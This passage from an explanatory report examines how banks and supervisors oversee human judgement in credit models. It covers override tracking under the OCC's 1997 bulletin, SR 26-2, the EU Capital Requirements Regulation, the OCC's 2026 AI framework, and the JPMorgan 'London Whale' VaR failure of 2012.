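Tiwari assembled the full package for one Lending Club borrower. It contained the model's raw output of 90% and a probability of default of 61%, which the system obtained by adjusting the raw output to match past default rates. It also listed seven influential inputs, two policy passages and four pieces of context from the database. Keeping both percentages is useful because someone who later found only the 90% would misunderstand the estimated risk.

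The test checked only that the pieces fitted together for this borrower. No reviewers took part, so there is no evidence yet that the separation helps people decide or explain a decision. In a separate test, the best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, so a reviewer could occasionally start from the wrong rule. The package also has no entries for the reviewer's reason, her authority or the outcome, so a lender would have to add them.

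The label "model evidence" can also hide an earlier judgement. The most influential input in the 2018 test data was the loan's interest rate, which Lending Club had set based on its own assessment of the borrower. Telling a borrower that she looks risky because her rate is high just repeats that assessment. To trace the real reason, an outsider would also need a record of how Lending Club set the rate.

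### Testing whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision

To test its records, a bank can draw 60 at random, including approvals, refusals, overrides and cases where the officer agreed with the model. It gives them to someone who had no part in the decisions and can't ask the officers for help. For each record, this person tries to:

1. rerun the right version of the model and get the same output;
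2. list what the officer had seen when she decided;
3. state her reason and find the evidence for it;
4. establish whether she had the time and authority to decide differently;
5. write the explanation that the applicant should have received, and compare it with the one the bank sent.

A record fails if the outsider has to guess at any step. If all 60 pass, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its records would fail, by the same calculation that set an upper limit on the water utilities' PD. The record of a wrong decision can still pass, but the outsider can then see where the decision went wrong. For the officer with 200 refusals a day, the record would show that she spent 2.4 minutes on the file, that a letter was left unopened and that a rule required her manager's consent. The bank would then have to question the people who set her workload and wrote that rule.

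## What bank supervisors ask for and what they have found

Bank supervisors are among the few outsiders who can demand such records and question the people who made them. How much they ask about human judgement varies by jurisdiction. EU law requires banks that use their own rating models to calculate capital requirements to analyse how loans performed after employees overrode the ratings. US authorities withdrew their most detailed guidance on overrides in April 2026 and replaced it with nothing as specific.

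### The US guidance on model risk

SR 11-7 was the main US document on model risk management for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

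Both versions rely on effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, these experts need to know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing and influence in the bank to make changes happen.

Suppose a validator at the bakery's bank suspects that the model overstates the risk of every firm with late-paying customers. Without expertise, he can't tell a real bias from a few unlucky cases. If he reports to the manager who launched the model, he has a reason to call the bias minor. And if the head of lending can ignore his report, the bank can keep using a faulty model despite the review.

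An officer who overrides the model on one bakery doesn't provide effective challenge, even if she is right, because the model will treat the next bakery the same way. But the reasons she records could help the validator show that the model is flawed. The agencies encourage banks to use such feedback when they develop models.

They also say that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its outputs with real outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement. This can be slow. For the 300 water utilities, the bank would need several years of data to find out whether the expert's PD of 0.25% or her colleague's 0.8% was closer.

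This advice covers judgement in a model's design, such as a prior or a constraint. SR 26-2 never mentions overrides of single decisions, and it mentions overlays only briefly, mainly as one possible response when a model no longer performs as expected.

The agencies' definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The formula that gives the bakery a PD of 8.2% is clearly a model, but the rule that sends the file to an officer and the limit on her overrides probably aren't, even though they determine whether she can act on the hospital's letter. The agencies let the bank choose the controls for anything outside the definition.

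SR 26-2 isn't binding, and the agencies say that a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for failing to comply with it. They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds that the bakery's bank has never tested its model therefore can't object simply because SR 26-2 recommends testing. She has to show that the omission made the bank unsafe or broke a law, which may be difficult before the model has caused losses.

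The agencies favor flexibility because a practice that suits one bank may be useless at another. A small lender with one simple model, for example, doesn't need the validation department of a global bank. But according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to reverse broader policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, because she thought the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

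### What the OCC used to say about overrides

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) was much more specific. Examiners had found several misuses of scoring models in the preceding months, including "excessive overrides". In a press release about the bulletin, the OCC (1997) warned that these can undermine a model's integrity.

The OCC sorted overrides by reason:

| Type | Basis for the override | Example at the bakery's bank |
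|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management has a special rule for certain applications | No loans to firms with unpaid taxes |
| Informational | The officer has information that the model lacks | The hospital's letter |
| Intuitive | Gut feeling | The baker seems reliable |

The OCC expected banks to count each type of override and measure how the loans performed. They should also set a maximum override rate and check whether a high rate meant the model was missing something important. Banks that relied on both a model and human judgement should regularly confirm that both were valid. The OCC wanted banks to phase out overrides "not demonstrated to be effective" as soon as possible.

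That last demand puts the burden of proof on the officer, which seems reasonable given how often officers made decisions worse in the lending studies. But a bank can normally meet it only for approvals, unless it lends to a sample of applicants its officers would refuse.

The OCC also tried to stop banks from hiding overrides in their referral queues. It defined two rates:

- The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom officers decline.
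- The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom officers approve.

In these scoring models, a higher score means a safer borrower. Some banks had no single cut-off and sent everyone in a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst. They left these applicants out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off.

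The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications:

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 210 | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 190 to 210 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Below 190 | 300 | 9 | 291 |

If the bank leaves out the middle band, its low-side rate is 9 in 300, or 3%. Under the OCC's method it is 89 in 500, or 17.8%. The high-side rate is 5% either way.

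The higher figure shows how many loans depend on an analyst's judgement, which gives the bank a reason to check how they turned out. It can also mislead, because an 18% override rate at this bank doesn't mean that staff are defying the model. The bank referred the 200 applicants so that an analyst would decide. The best solution is to report the middle band separately, along with its defaults.

The bulletin also covered discrimination. A lender that relies only on scores can treat two applicants with different scores differently, because they aren't in the same position. Once officers can override the scores, they may make exceptions more readily for one group than for another. The OCC told examiners to look for this by comparing applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from a protected group who had similar scores.

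Suppose a man and a woman both score 195. A loan officer phones the man about his overdraft, learns that a late-paying customer caused it, and approves the loan. The officer refuses the woman without phoning her. An examiner can see the problem only by comparing the two files, because his contains a good reason for the override and her score is correct. The OCC therefore advised banks to give applicants similar help and to set clear rules on who may override a score and when.

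A less obvious recommendation was to keep a log of events that could affect lending, which many banks didn't have. If the override rate triples in September and the log shows that the bank raised its sales targets in July, the validator has a possible cause to investigate.

On the day SR 26-2 came out, the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin and the OCC's own handbook on model risk. SR 26-2 contains no equivalent of the two override rates, the maximum rate or the comparison between groups. The 1997 bulletin referred banks to the OCC's handbook on credit card lending for descriptions of the tracking reports. That handbook isn't on the list of withdrawn documents, so some of the advice may survive there. Treating similar applicants differently because of their sex or race remains illegal.

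The withdrawal may change little at banks that already track overrides, since they have commercial reasons to continue. A bank setting up its first scoring model is more likely to be affected, because it no longer has a short official list of what to measure.

### Examining language models and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers the bakery's logistic regression but probably not a language model that reads the same file and rates the applicant.

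In April the OCC said the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. They seem to have been slow to do so, as the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July. According to FedScoop, the FDIC later published a separate request about its IT examinations, asking how examiners could tell unsafe uses of technology from properly controlled experiments, a broader question than who reviews a loan decision.

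In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. They also asked about human oversight and kill switches. Unnamed people familiar with the discussions told CNA that the regulators were mainly gathering information and weren't yet telling banks what to do.

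State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many of these banks are presumably well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, so the playbook could matter more to them than the federal guidance does.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong and how much a system can do alone, rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple program that can send payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

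The OCC's framework uses "human-in-the-loop" for oversight by approval and "human-on-the-loop" for oversight by monitoring, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring counts as oversight only if the person has the authority and practical ability to step in.

Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, "high". An agent that approved a loan by itself would therefore be one tier above an agent that advised a loan officer.

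The lower tier makes sense only if the officer actually decides. If she has 2.4 minutes to confirm each refusal, the system is close to deciding alone, whatever the bank calls it. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the framework lets examiners check for this by considering whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe's own advice is that merely naming a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight.

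The framework creates no new requirements either, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. For instance, a bank "may" document when a person must review an output, but doesn't have to. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI. It states in a footnote that the text was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but doesn't name that person, so readers can't tell who answers for the result.

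### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets binding rules on human judgement for banks that use their own rating models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks have a reason to underestimate risk, because a lower probability of default (PD) usually means a lower capital requirement. An officer who moves a borrower to a safer grade can therefore save the bank money even if the loan is no safer.

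Article 174 requires banks to supplement a statistical rating model with human judgement and oversight. The people involved must consider relevant information that the model doesn't use, which for the bakery would include the hospital's letter. The bank must also document how it combines their judgement with the model's results.

Article 172 requires a bank to document when staff may override the inputs or the outputs, and who approves this. The bank must then analyse how the affected loans performed, including a breakdown by the person responsible. This goes further than the 1997 US bulletin, which called for results by type of override.

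Covering changes to inputs closes the gap officers exploited at the European bank that banned overrides, but only if a bank's records show those changes. An analysis of that bank's official records would have found no overrides.

Override results for individual officers can also be misleading, because they are based on few defaults. A bank should combine several years of an officer's results before rewarding or blaming her.

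The European Banking Authority (EBA) added detail in its 2017 guidelines on estimating PDs. Banks should compare how well the model works before and after overrides. They should also limit how far overrides can lower a risk estimate, but needn't limit changes that raise it. This asymmetry protects the capital calculation against optimistic staff, but applying the same limits to lending decisions could do harm by blocking large increases in credit like those in the trade-credit trial.

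In its guide to internal models, the ECB explains how it interprets the law, and in 2025 it added a chapter on machine learning. It expects banks to be able to explain such models and to show that better performance justifies their complexity. The constraints and readable models described earlier help banks meet these expectations, since a bank that replaced a simple model with a complex one for a tiny gain in AUC would struggle to defend the choice.

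In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Unlike the US agencies, the PRA explicitly includes models whose inputs come from expert judgement. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that have a material effect on the business, even if the rules aren't models. A complicated set of referral and override rules could therefore come under SS1/23 but not SR 26-2.

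| Document | Main audience | What it covers on human judgement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | US banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Effective challenge and judgement in a model's design | No |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | OCC examiners | Review and monitoring of generative AI and agents | No |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation | EU banks using their own rating models for capital | Combining judgement with models, and tracking overrides by person | Yes |
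| ECB guide to internal models | Such banks under direct ECB supervision | How the ECB interprets those rules | Not in itself |
| SS1/23 | UK banks with approved capital models | Expert judgement, validation and adjustments | No, but the PRA expects banks to follow it |

The table leaves out rules that apply for other reasons, such as the EU's AI Act and data-protection law. Banks can be under pressure to follow a document even if it isn't binding. For example, few banks would ignore the ECB's guide when applying for permission to use a model, because the ECB can refuse.

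The binding EU rules are also limited to protecting the capital calculation at banks with approved rating models. A lender that uses a standard formula for capital but a boosted model to approve loans has no duty under Article 172 to track its officers' overrides.

### What inspections have found

The largest published exercise is the ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models, in which the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks between 2017 and 2021. In 2021 it reported more than 5,800 findings, about 29 per investigation, and classed roughly 30% of them as serious. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines their capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the models covered.

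This is good evidence that outside reviewers found important faults that the banks' own staff had missed or left alone, even though all these banks already had to validate their models. But the totals cover everything from missing data to poor documentation, so they don't show how much of the problem came from human judgement. The change in capital doesn't show this either, because an optimistic estimate can have the same effect on capital whether it comes from an expert or a formula.

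The ECB's review of overlays and the FCA's review of trading controls both found that firms had overlays or trading limits, but at some firms it was unclear who should question them.

The PRA's letters showed that UK banks had been slow to test whether adjustments improved their loss estimates. The letters concerned provisions, so they don't show how well the same banks test overrides on individual loans.

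Few banks used complex machine learning in their capital rating models when the EBA consulted them in 2021, according to its 2023 report on the responses. The EBA warned that the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is for staff to exercise the judgement that Article 174 requires. Staff can't allow for what a model leaves out unless they know roughly what it includes. Banks' use of AI has grown since 2021, so the consultation is a poor guide to current practice.

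Much of what supervisors published in 2026 concerned what they may ask banks, and the answers usually stay private. Inspection reports on individual banks are confidential in the US, the UK and the euro area. Confidentiality encourages banks to be open with examiners and avoids alarming depositors, but it also prevents researchers from checking whether the banks with the best oversight make the best decisions.

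Even the published findings don't resolve that question, because inspections have no comparison group. Suppose examiners find poorly documented overrides at 20 of 50 banks. To learn whether documentation improves lending, they would have to compare defaults at those 20 banks with defaults at the other 30, allowing for differences between their borrowers. They would also need to know about the good applicants each bank refused. A count of weaknesses shows only where banks fell short of what examiners expected, and it depends on how thoroughly the examiners looked.

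EU banks should already have analyses of the loans whose model grades their staff overrode, because Article 172 requires them. Supervisors could collect these analyses, remove the names and publish the combined results. The results could show how often borrowers defaulted when staff had moved them to a safer grade, compared with borrowers whom the model had placed in that grade. They wouldn't cover rejected applicants, but they would be better evidence of the value of overrides than another count of missing documents.

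### The JPMorgan losses of 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office in London had built a position so large that other traders called the person behind it the "London Whale". The failure is public in unusual detail because it led to a US Senate investigation. The main sources are the Senate subcommittee's report of March 2013 and the bank's own report from that January.

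The office measured its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 its VaR rose above its $95 million limit. Late that month the office switched to a new model, which halved its VaR from $132 million to $66 million and brought it within the limit, although the position was no less risky.

The analyst who developed the new model had never built a VaR model before and, according to the bank's report, didn't have enough support. Staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting figures from one to the next. The analyst had meant one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 10 / 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 / 105, or 9.5%. The bank concluded that this error probably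 halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

JPMorgan had a separate group of model reviewers, who noticed the manual spreadsheets and said the office should automate them, but approved the model anyway. The office, which was over its limit, had pressed them to finish quickly. In its report, the bank found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. The office never automated the process, and nobody followed up until the losses had become a crisis. The bank found the faulty formula only after it had decided in May to return to the old model.

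The reviewers had enough expertise to spot one serious weakness, though they missed the formula. They clearly lacked the other two conditions for effective challenge, which are enough independence to resist the pressure and enough influence to make sure that the office carried out their recommendation.

Other people could also have stopped the trades. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. Managers raised some limits and let other breaches continue. When another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The figure was an extreme scenario rather than a forecast, so it was partly luck that it came close to the final loss. It was still a reason to investigate, and dismissing it was a costly case of algorithm aversion.

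The derivatives didn't trade often enough to have one clear price, so traders also had to use judgement to choose a value within a range. They had usually chosen one near the middle, but as losses grew they moved towards the end of the range that made the losses look smaller. The small team that was supposed to check these values accepted them. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the first quarter by $459 million. In September 2013 it agreed to pay about $920 million to four US and UK regulators.

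People were involved at every step, from building the model to checking the prices. But the case doesn't show that the bank would have been safer without them. The traders had chosen the position themselves, and the old VaR model was useful as a warning only because somebody had set a limit for it. The case also can't show how often reviewers fail, because when a reviewer blocks a bad model, there is no multibillion-dollar loss for a Senate committee to investigate.

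Supervisors didn't stop JPMorgan's losses either. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for failing to investigate repeated breaches of the bank's limits. SR 11-7, which advises banks to subject their models to effective challenge, had been out for ten months when the reviewers approved the model. An examiner would have had to ask what happened to the independent review group's last recommendation to discover the problem, because checking only that the group existed would have revealed nothing wrong.
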